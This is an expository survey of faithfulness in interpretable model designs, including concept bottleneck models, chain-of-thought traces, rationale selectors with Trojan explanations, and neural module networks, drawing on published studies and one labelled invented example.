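# Whether faithfulness at an interface layer explains a model with opaque components

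## What does an interface-level explanation explain, and what does it leave opaque?

Machine-learning models that classify images or answer questions are usually large neural networks, and nobody can tell from the millions or billions of numbers inside such a network why it produced a particular output. One response is to build the model with a readable stage in the middle, called an interface layer. A bird classifier can score a photograph for attributes such as "curved beak" and "talons" and then compute the species from those scores. A language model can write out some reasoning before it answers. An interface-level explanation accounts for an output by citing what the layer contained. For example, it might say that the label was "hawk" because the "curved beak" score was high.

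The interface layer has learned networks on either side of it. One produces the layer's contents, and another (sometimes the same one) turns them into an output. These networks are opaque, meaning nobody understands in any detail how they work. An interface-level explanation therefore covers only part of the process that leads from input to output. How much it explains depends on what researchers have shown about that part, and they use "faithful" for several different findings.

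### Faithfulness and plausibility

In their opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often confused: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if developers train a text generator on explanations that humans wrote and attach it to a finished classifier, its explanations will tend to sound right whatever the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

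They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because the more sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. This is why they advise keeping human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility.

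Builders often describe models with an interface layer as "inherently interpretable", but Jacovi and Goldberg treat that description as an unverified claim. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a yes-or-no standard would reject every explanation.

The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Definitions of faithfulness also differ. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if people who have read it can predict the model's answers to similar questions better than people who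 have not. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the mechanisms inside the model.

An interface layer lets experimenters intervene, which most explanations do not. They can set a variable to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream. If the explanation cites the beak score, for example, they can alter that score and see whether the label changes.

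### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for deep networks and wrote the model as a composition of two functions:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The concept detector g maps it to a list of scores, one for each named concept, and the label head f maps the scores to the label y. Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another to sort bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes. In the bird model, g was Inception-v3, a deep image network, and f was a single linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.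 Anyone can inspect these weights to see how the scores determine the label, but Inception-v3 offers no comparable way to see how it produces the scores.

In a strict CBM, the label head receives only the scores. Once the scores are fixed, changing the photograph does not affect the prediction, so the scores screen off the input from the output. This follows from the model's architecture and holds however badly the detector performs.

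The named concepts may not capture everything in the photograph that bears on the true species. Whether they do depends on the birds and on which concepts someone chose. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) call the assumption that nothing relevant is missing the Markovian assumption. They write it as I(y; x | c) = 0, meaning that the input x carries no further information about the true label y once the true concepts c are known. The assumption fails if the list omits tail length and only tail length separates two species. The model still makes every prediction from its scores alone, but it either loses accuracy or carries the missing information in scores named for other concepts.

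A hard score is 0 if the concept is absent and 1 if it is present, while a soft score is the detector's probability, such as 0.9. In the hard version that Havasi and colleagues describe, the label head accepts only zeros and ones, and the model averages the head's predictions over the possible combinations, weighting each combination by the probability that the detector assigns to it. In the soft version, the probabilities go straight into the head. Soft scores tend to give more accurate labels, partly because of an unwelcome effect called leakage, in which small differences in probability can carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts express.

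How much of it occurs depends partly on training, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the detector learns to reproduce human annotations of the concepts, while the head learns separately to predict labels from those same annotations. The parts meet only when the model goes into use. At that point a head that learned from clean annotations has to work with a detector's imperfect scores, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists among the drawbacks of the method. In sequential training the detector learns first, from annotations only. Developers then freeze it and train the head on the scores it actually produces. In joint training both parts learn at once, and the training procedure minimises a weighted sum:

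total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

The label loss measures how far f(g(x)) lies from the true label. The concept loss measures how far the scores g(x) lie from the annotated concepts, added up over all the concepts. Both run over the whole training set. The developers choose λ (lambda), a positive number that sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model turns into an ordinary network whose middle layer may hold anything at all. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, and obtained these errors on held-out data:

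| Training | What the label head learns from | Species error, birds | Concept error, birds | Grading error, knees (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Human annotations | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Scores from a frozen detector | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Scores from a detector still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

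Later authors summarise the trade-off in different ways. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that joint training gives the best labels, independent training gives the best concept scores, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* calls sequential training a reasonable compromise. Neither summary fits the original figures very well. Sequential training did no better than independent training on the bird task and only a little better on the knee task, and the jointly trained bird model had a slightly lower concept error than the other two.

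Under joint training, the label loss also shapes the detector, so concept scores can drift away from the concepts they are named for when that improves label prediction. The size of this effect is less clear. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) places the risk at small values of λ, where most of the detector's training signal comes from the label head. The paper adds that training on concept annotations alone does not solve the problem. If every annotated example of "wings" has a blue background, the detector may learn to use the background as evidence for wings.

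### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Earlier sentences can therefore affect later ones, and the answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats the chain as an intermediate variable between question and answer. With x for the prompt, z for the reasoning trace and y for the answer, the model draws first one and then the other:

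z from p(z | x), then y from p(y | x, z)

The probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x is a sum over every trace z it might have written, p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z). Writing a trace first helps when each of the two steps is easier to model than going directly from prompt to answer.

The second step depends on the input x as well as the trace z, whereas in a strict CBM it would be p(y | z). In ordinary chain of thought, a language model keeps the prompt in its context while it writes the answer, so the prompt can influence the answer through a bypass, a route that does not pass through the trace. Koh and colleagues had already described the same structure in image models. They noted that if a network predicts the label from both the concepts and the raw input, nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation, because a side channel runs from the input to the label.

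Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the contrast into three conditions that a trace can meet or fail. A trace is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is given, that is, if I(x; y | z) is close to zero, so that the trace nearly screens off the answer from the prompt. A strict CBM meets this condition by construction for its own predictions, but whether a chain of thought meets it is an empirical question. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The three conditions are logically independent. For example, a trace is sufficient but not necessary if it contains everything needed to settle the answer but the model answers directly from the prompt. It is necessary but not complete if the answer depends both on the trace and on a hint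 in the prompt that the trace never mentions. Experimenters can try to measure how much the prompt influences the answer directly and how much it does so through the trace.

CBMs and chains of thought also differ in which steps are opaque. A CBM has two parts, and in the usual design one of them, the label head, is simple enough to inspect. With a chain of thought, the same network writes both the trace and the answer, so the step from trace to answer is as opaque as the step from prompt to trace.

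Text systems can come closer to the strict form. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a system in which a language model translates a word problem into a symbolic language, and a deterministic solver, which follows fixed rules of inference, works out the answer from the translation. The reasoning is then faithful as long as the translation is correct, but that is a large condition because the language model doing the translation is opaque.

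### Three claims about the layer

The proviso in *Logic-LM* combines two claims that need separate names. The first is that the output comes from the contents of the interface layer, and the second is that those contents represent the problem correctly. A third claim concerns how the components work.

Interface faithfulness means that the output depends causally on the contents of the interface layer in the way the explanation describes. Researchers can test this by intervening on the layer. If the label head is linear, its weights already show how the output depends on each concept, and a strict concept bottleneck model (CBM) also rules out any path from input to output that bypasses the layer. Even a strict CBM doesn't guarantee that the output depends on any particular concept. If the head gives "talons" a weight of zero, an explanation that cites the talons is false.

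An entry in the layer tracks the thing it is named after if it varies with that thing and because of it. Concept accuracy, the usual statistic, measures only whether the two vary together. A score for curved beaks could also match the beaks in a sample of photographs if it followed something else that happens to accompany them. Testing whether the score depends on the beak itself requires changing the beak in the photograph and seeing whether the score changes.

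A component account describes how an opaque component computes its output. For the detector, it would describe which patterns the detector picks out, in what order, and how it combines them into a score of 0.9.

None of these claims entails the next. An intervention on the layer overwrites whatever the detector produced, so its result is not evidence of where the original score came from. If a random-number generator replaced the detector, the label head would respond to a beak score of 0.9 exactly as before. The explanation would still be faithful at the interface, but the score would no longer track the beak. Tracking, in turn, does not entail a component account. Even if a score rose and fell with the beak's curvature in every test anyone could devise, the tests would not show how the network gets from pixels to curvature.

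In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a study of the standard bird benchmark, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report two kinds of failure in concept bottleneck models (CBMs). The label predictor may rely on information that the named concepts do not express, for instance by bypassing the concept scores. Or it may use only the scores, while the detector derives "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole. Moreau and colleagues call a CBM's explanation faithful only if the model detects the concepts properly and the scores carry nothing beyond their intended meaning. By that definition, a model that detects concepts poorly gives unfaithful explanations even when its label predictor does exactly what the explanation describes. Knowing which test an author ran therefore matters more than whether they call the explanation faithful.

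Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give a general reason to separate claims about a model from claims about the world. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, not with the world, so a more precise explanation only describes the model in more detail. They apply this even to circuit-level accounts, which trace a computation through the parts of a network. Such an account could show exactly which arrangements of pixels raise the beak score, but we would still have to examine birds to learn whether those arrangements are beaks.

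Whether a score tracks a concept can be confused with whether the concept causes the label in reality, but the two questions are separate. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. A CBM could then use a well-tracked swelling score to predict arthritis, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not affect the arthritis. The interventions at issue change the predicted concept inside the model, not the patient's condition. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between causal transparency and causal reliability, neither of which implies the other. A model is causally transparent if a user can understand the causal structure of its decision process, and causally reliable if that structure agrees with the causes at work in the world.

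### An invented example

This example uses an imaginary concept bottleneck model (CBM) with invented numbers. It has two soft scores and a label head that anyone can check by hand.

hawk score = 3 × (curved beak) + 1 × (talons) − 2

A positive result means "hawk". For one photograph, the detector gives 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.4 for "talons". The result is 2.7 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.1, so the label is "hawk", and the screen shows the curved beak as the explanation.

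Someone now sets the beak score to 0.1 by hand and leaves the talon score at 0.4. The result falls to 0.3 + 0.4 − 2 = −1.3, and the label changes. Setting the talon score to zero instead would leave the result at 0.7, and the label would still be "hawk". The explanation was therefore correct to single out the beak score, and it is faithful at the interface. With the talon score at 0.4, the label is "hawk" whenever the beak score exceeds roughly 0.53, and no fact about the detector could change that.

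Next, someone restores the original scores and blurs the beak in the photograph until no person could say whether it is curved. The detector now gives 0.88 for "curved beak", so the result is 2.64 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.04 and the label is still "hawk". Pasting the bird onto a different background lowers the beak score to 0.2 and the result to −1.0. The detector has been responding to the background rather than the beak, perhaps because the hawks in its training photographs were mostly in flight against open sky.

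The two experiments do not conflict, since one changes the score and the other changes the photograph. But they show that two definitions of faithfulness can give different results. In the test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an observer sees the explanation and has to predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If the related inputs here are other combinations of scores, the observer will predict every label correctly. If they are altered photographs, the observer will expect the blurred beak to matter and will be wrong.

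After both experiments, the experimenters know that the background drives the beak score, but they still can't explain how the detector itself works. They don't know what it extracts from the background or how its millions of parameters turn that into a score of 0.88.

### The dispute

One reading of the example is that the explanation is faithful at its own level, because it correctly describes how scores determine the label. The fault lies in the detector, which the explanation never described. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, call what these models provide "selective interpretability", meaning that the reasoning is transparent at the level of concepts even where feature extraction remains complex. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) formalizes the idea by making faithfulness relative to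 a measure of error that matters to the interpreter, so an explanation can be exact where it needs to be and abstract elsewhere. Philosophers of science have long defended explanations at one level that leave out the levels beneath.

The opposing view is that the explanation has only moved the question into the detector. Someone who asks why this photograph was classified as a hawk learns that the beak score was high, but not why it was high, because the detector is the component that made the model opaque. Havasi and colleagues make a version of this complaint about leakage. They write that when a small change in the score for "fur" flips an animal classifier's label, the operator would need in-depth knowledge of the concept predictor to understand why. An operator who wants to know what the sky has to do with the beak score in the hawk model is in much the same position, even though the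 label head is clear.

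## Can an explanation that is faithful by construction still mislead?

Around 2020, researchers in natural language processing argued over this question for two kinds of model. One kind classifies a text from a few selected words, which serve as the explanation. The other answers a question by running a small program that people can read. Critics showed that the learned parts of both kinds could behave in ways a reader of the explanation would not expect, even though the designs seemed to guarantee faithfulness.

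### Select-then-predict models

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola split a text classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and marks some of its words. The predictor computes the label from the marked words alone, so these words form an interface layer between two opaque components. Lei and colleagues called them a rationale, and later papers often call them a highlight. In one of their examples, a beer review comes with five stars for the beer's look, and the words to mark are "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

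Nobody shows the selector which words to choose. The two networks train together on texts and labels, and training minimises a cost of this form:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of marked words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between marked and unmarked words)

The prediction error trains the selector to choose words that are enough to predict the label. The λ₁ term keeps the highlight short, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues tested the highlights on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence by topic. Of the words the model marked for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on attention weights. This is evidence that the highlights were plausible.

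The case for faithfulness rests on the architecture. The predictor never receives the unmarked words, so they can affect the label only through the choice of highlight. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which introduced FRESH, a variant with two separately trained networks, calls the method "faithful by construction" for this reason. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the original design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. As with a strict concept bottleneck model, the guarantee does not cover how the model produces the layer's contents.

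### Trojan explanations

Because the selector reads the whole text, it can predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a toy case in which the selector marks only the first word when the label is 0 and only the last word when the label is 1. The predictor can then get every label right from the marked word's position, so the highlight is short and sufficient but doesn't explain the label. To prevent this, the paper adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unmarked words, and training penalises the selector when this network does well. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, replied that a selector could mark all the relevant words and still encode the label in its selection.

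Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, named the general problem "Trojan explanation". A Trojan explanation carries information in a form its readers would not expect. The pattern of marked positions might encode the label, or an arbitrary property of the marked text might, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. The absence of evidence for every other class can also signal a label.

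To see whether real models left room for this, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, which records the marked positions but none of the words. These were some of its accuracies:

| Task | Chance | Mask from the model of Lei and colleagues | Mask from FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| AGNews (topic of news stories) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
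| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Elec (sentiment of electronics reviews) | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| Evidence Inference (findings of medical trials) | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that the result shows only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores the signal in the mask, not that the predictor uses it. A mask could also reveal the label when the selector is working as intended. If favourable reviews tend to open with their verdict, such a selector will mark words near the beginning of them. A signal that yields 59.7% on a two-way task can also account for only a small part of a good classifier's performance.

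Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give a clearer case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, using images of handwritten digits. They examined L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. Given only the one pixel the selector chose from each image, the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel gives almost no information about which digit an image shows, but its position can serve as a code for the ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also trained a separate evaluator on random subsets of pixels, so it could not learn the selector's code. Given the same single pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, close to guessing. The predictor must have been using the code, because it had no other source for its accuracy.

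Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how such codes can arise even when the training data contain no misleading pattern. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to mark a full stop more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. Full stops are unrelated to sentiment, but in the selector's output they now correlate with positive labels. The predictor learns this correlation, and training then rewards the selector for strengthening it. A marked pattern Z can therefore be independent of the label Y in the data, so that P(Y | Z) = P(Y), while P(Y | Z, g) differs from P(Y) when a selector g does the marking.

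In one of their experiments, a predictor learned from a random 10% of the words in each beer review and reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. But the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so memorisation may explain part of the result. Their attack test is better evidence. They trained a second selector to find words in negative reviews that would make the predictor output "positive", and vice versa. The selector succeeded at high rates against the standard model, but only about half the time after they trained the predictor to treat such words as noise.

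*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines the requirement as follows: learning that a particular selector chose these features should not change the probability of the label. The full stop and the single pixel both violate it, much as leakage does in concept scores. Violations are harder to detect. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a deliberate attempt to get encoded predictions past Jethani and colleagues' evaluator by choosing words according to how strongly they favour the predicted label. On film reviews, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy with ten such words, and the test did not flag them as a code. The words really were associated with the label, so an evaluator that had never seen the selector could also use them.

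### The dominant selector

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure that needs no code. A dominant selector settles on a label and then marks words that will lead the predictor to the same label, whether or not those words influenced its own decision. They illustrate it with an invented film review:

"Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

Suppose that "Iran" correlates more strongly with negative labels in the training data than "disappointed" does, since "disappointed" also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid citing a country's name as the reason for a bad review. The selector then reaches "negative" because of "Iran" but marks "disappointed". The predictor sees only that word and outputs "negative". Because the selector marks "disappointed"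 only after classifying the review as negative, the word predicts the label very well within this model, even if it is unreliable in reviews generally.

Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive. Someone who saw only the highlight would conclude that the model gave too much weight to a negative word, and would miss its bias against Iran. The highlight is still accurate about the predictor, whose output depended only on the word "disappointed" in the review. Intervening on the highlight would confirm this.

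Jacovi and Goldberg did not measure how often this happens, but Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours a similar omission, of features that matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. In their example, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines whether heart imaging or a chest x-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. A selector can use the troponin value to choose whether to mark the imaging or the x-ray, but leave troponin itself unmarked. The predictor can then infer which test is relevant from which one is marked. On artificial data with one such feature, three jointly trained methods marked it in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case. When Jethani and colleagues instead trained the predictor on random subsets of the features, so that it could not adapt to the selector, the selector marked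 the feature every time.

Zheng and colleagues attribute both failures to a selector that nobody understands. They imagine a hidden classifier that reads the full text and makes the decision, after which the selector highlights the three most positive or most negative words to match it. The highlights would look very reasonable. A single network could learn to imitate this whole process, and accepting its highlights at face value would then be no different from accepting the output of an ordinary black-box classifier. They ask what is interpretable about the model if the predictor may be a black box and the selector is one too.

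They also tested how predictable real selectors are. In sentences from film reviews, they replaced one word with another of similar meaning and kept the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The highlight changed in about 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for another. The first model was more accurate, and more than 70% of its highlight changes affected a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give. These results are evidence that people cannot anticipate the selector, but a selector can be unstable without deciding in advance.

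### Neural module networks

In a neural module network, a parser translates a sentence into a program, and small learned networks called modules carry out the steps. For "all the dogs are black", the program is:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should locate every dog in the image, filter should keep the black ones, and count should give the number of dogs in each group. The sentence is true if the two numbers are equal. People can read the program and inspect what each module produced. But training usually rewards only correct final answers, so it doesn't require the find module to locate dogs.

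In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured whether modules do what their names suggest, which they called module-wise faithfulness. They used the datasets NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and DROP, in which it answers questions about a passage of text. Annotators recorded the correct output of every module, such as a box around each dog, for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP examples. The evaluation used correct programs throughout so that parser mistakes would not count against the modules.

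On the photographs, a module scored well if it picked out the annotated objects and little else. The candidate boxes available to the models capped the score at 0.89.

| Model on NLVR2 | Answer accuracy | Module-wise faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count with two further changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first three models differ in their count module. Layer-count is the most expressive. It receives the visual features of the candidate boxes and the probabilities that find or filter assigned to them, so it can learn to recognise and count the dogs itself. Once it does, wrong answers no longer help train find and filter. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but count still returned the correct number.

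Sum-count has no learned parameters and adds up the boxes' probabilities. Its total is right only if the earlier modules produce sensible probabilities. It can count the same object more than once when boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count uses fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. Neither module has access to the visual features.

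Subramanian and colleagues made further changes aimed directly at the find and filter modules. They pre-trained both on another dataset that records where objects are. They also removed the surrounding words before computing the representation of the word that a module was meant to use, because language networks mix context into their representation of each word. In "red car", the representation of "car" may already express redness, so find might select only red cars and leave filter nothing to remove.

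On DROP, where lower faithfulness scores are better, supervising the outputs of some modules improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. A module that could extract an answer directly, without the intermediate steps, raised answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5.

Good answers were therefore weak evidence that the modules did what their names described. Even the best model for photographs reached only about half of the attainable score. More faithful modules also did not always generalise better. On NLVR2, the least faithful model tended to do best on new kinds of program, whereas on DROP, supervising the modules raised performance on new operations from 32.3 to 78.3.

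Later work has improved the modules without removing the need to check them. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) trained a network to give consistent outputs when two questions share a step, and the network's faithfulness score fell from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better). *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, says developers can either restrict the modules, which limits what they can learn, or supervise them, which takes more annotation. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) acknowledges that some modules have no correct outputs that developers can extract for training.

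### Unfaithful or misaligned?

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the program is not a faithful explanation of such a model, because readers cannot reliably predict the modules' outputs from it. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree with this use of "faithful". They consider the program faithful because it describes precisely which modules ran and how they fed into one another. In their view, the problem is that people who read "find[dogs]" expect the module to find dogs.

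Jacovi and Goldberg borrow two terms from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution assigns a chain of causes to a decision, and social attribution reads human-like intentions into that chain. People read intentions into things very readily. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg say an explanation has aligned faithfulness if it describes the causal chain accurately and the model also behaves the way people will infer from that chain.

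Readers might take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything the decision used, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. The selector may have already determined the prediction when it chose the highlight, in which case the highlight is not a summary. Nor does the highlight fit the description of evidence, because the model is designed to select first and predict second.

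Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Subramanian and colleagues on the facts about module networks. The modules ran in the stated order, but the `find` module often failed to do what its name describes. In the terms used earlier, the output depended on the interface layer, but the layer's entries did not track what they named. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" only for the causal dependence, while Subramanian and colleagues also require tracking.

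The choice of word affects what would count as a repair. Renaming find as "module 1" would remove the false expectation, and with it the misalignment, without changing the model, but readers would then learn very little from the program. Subramanian and colleagues could not compute their score for a module without a stated task, because it would have no correct output to compare with. Their measure has the advantage of a fixed standard, the annotations, whereas alignment depends on what particular people expect, which Jacovi and Goldberg say varies with the task and the use. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) went further in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, making the success of an explanation depend partly on what the reader understands from it.

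Keeping the causal claim separate shows exactly what the architecture guarantees. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that write out an intermediate structure before answering. When an external tool computes the answer from the structure, the answer follows edits to the structure far more reliably, but the paper notes that this does not address whether the model itself learns to rely on the structure.

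The term "misaligned" fits the dominant selector less well, because the problem there does not depend on a reader's expectations. The highlight in the film review leaves out "Iran", and anyone could confirm that this word is a cause of the label by changing it. The highlight correctly describes the step from marked words to label, but it is seriously incomplete as an explanation of why the whole model called the review negative. Whether a misnamed module makes an explanation false, rather than incomplete or confusing, is a separate question about what names contribute to an explanation.

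### Predict-select-verify

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed making the prediction before selecting the highlight, so that the highlight could only serve as evidence. The predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight, and the system accepts it only if the same predictor gives the same label to the highlighted words alone. The selector therefore cannot influence the decision, which rules out both Trojan explanations and dominant selectors. The model also stays as accurate as a classifier that reads the full text, whereas select-then-predict models are often less accurate.

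Many highlights will pass the check, and some are trivial, such as the single word "nice" in a long and mixed product review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also asked why a model chose one label rather than another. In one of their examples, a model classified a business story about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model chose "business". Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the wrong label. A developer can learn from this which words change the label.

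The remedy gives up the property that made highlights attractive, because the predictor is now an ordinary opaque classifier that reads the whole text, and words outside the highlight can influence the label directly. Verification establishes that the highlighted words alone would have been enough for the same label, but not that they produced it. Suppose the new predictor calls the film review negative because of "Iran", but would also give a negative label to "disappointed" alone. The highlight "disappointed" then passes verification, and the bias stays hidden as before. This does not breach Jacovi and Goldberg's guarantee, since they do not present the highlight as a complete account of the evidence. But it means their remedy does not address the most troubling feature of their own example.

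Zheng and colleagues objected to the verification step because a text with most of its words removed is unlike the texts a classifier normally reads, so the classifier's response to it may be arbitrary. They also prefer highlights that come before the prediction. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that an explanation shaped by unusual inputs is socially misaligned, because people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly prepared for this by including randomly highlighted texts in the predictor's training. A stricter solution would consider only realistic inputs, but *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that this can make an explanation substantially harder to compute. Recognising a realistic input may require another large learned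 model.

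## Can a concept score be used without tracking the concept it is named after?

In a module network, `find[dogs]` can contribute to the answer without locating any dogs. The scores in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) can fail in a similar way, for two reasons. One is leakage, where a score carries information about the answer beyond the concept itself. The other is that the detector may compute the score from a proxy, something that tends to accompany the concept, as the sky accompanied curved beaks in the invented hawk model. Either can happen without the other. A score that rises and falls with the beak can still encode the species in its decimal places. A detector that responds only to the sky can output just zeros and ones, with no decimal places to hold extra information.

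### How label information gets into a score

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage on handwritten digits with every four and five removed. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept applied to any image, so a classifier given their true values could only guess. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a detector on the concepts alone and froze it. A second network, trained to predict odd or even from the detector's two soft scores, was right 69% of the time.

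The scores were informative because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine may lie closer to that boundary than a zero, and the score preserves the difference. The "four" score correlated strongly (−0.72) with the direction along which the images varied most, and an image's position along that direction was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The detector's training had not involved the distinction between odd and even, so training the detector first and separately does not prevent leakage.

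Joint training adds an incentive for scores to carry information beyond the concept, because the label loss rewards any score that helps predict the label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) jointly trained models on knee x-rays with only one concept each, and compared them with predictors trained on the annotated value of the same concept. Across ten concepts, the predictors' grading error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. So a single score carried a good deal of information about the grade that the concept does not contain.

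Margeloiu and colleagues judged that sequentially trained models did about as well as the annotated concept. But their figures also fit the digit experiment, because the sequential model had a lower error than the annotated concept in nine of ten cases and the same error in the tenth.

Training favors leakage more when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated artificial data from three independent quantities, with a positive label whenever at least two were above zero, and trained a joint model with concepts for only two of the three. The model reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two concepts. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of the joint model's two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with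 an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed score to hold the missing information did not help much, because that score did not reliably capture the missing concept.

A list of concept scores can carry more information than the concepts' names suggest, even when every score is rounded to 0 or 1. In another experiment with digits, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images and treated the side on which an image fell as a "concept", though it had no meaning. A network that received these hard scores told odd digits from even ones with 56% accuracy when it had one concept and 78% when it had a hundred. With soft scores, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Together, a hundred hard scores narrow down an image's position in the space.

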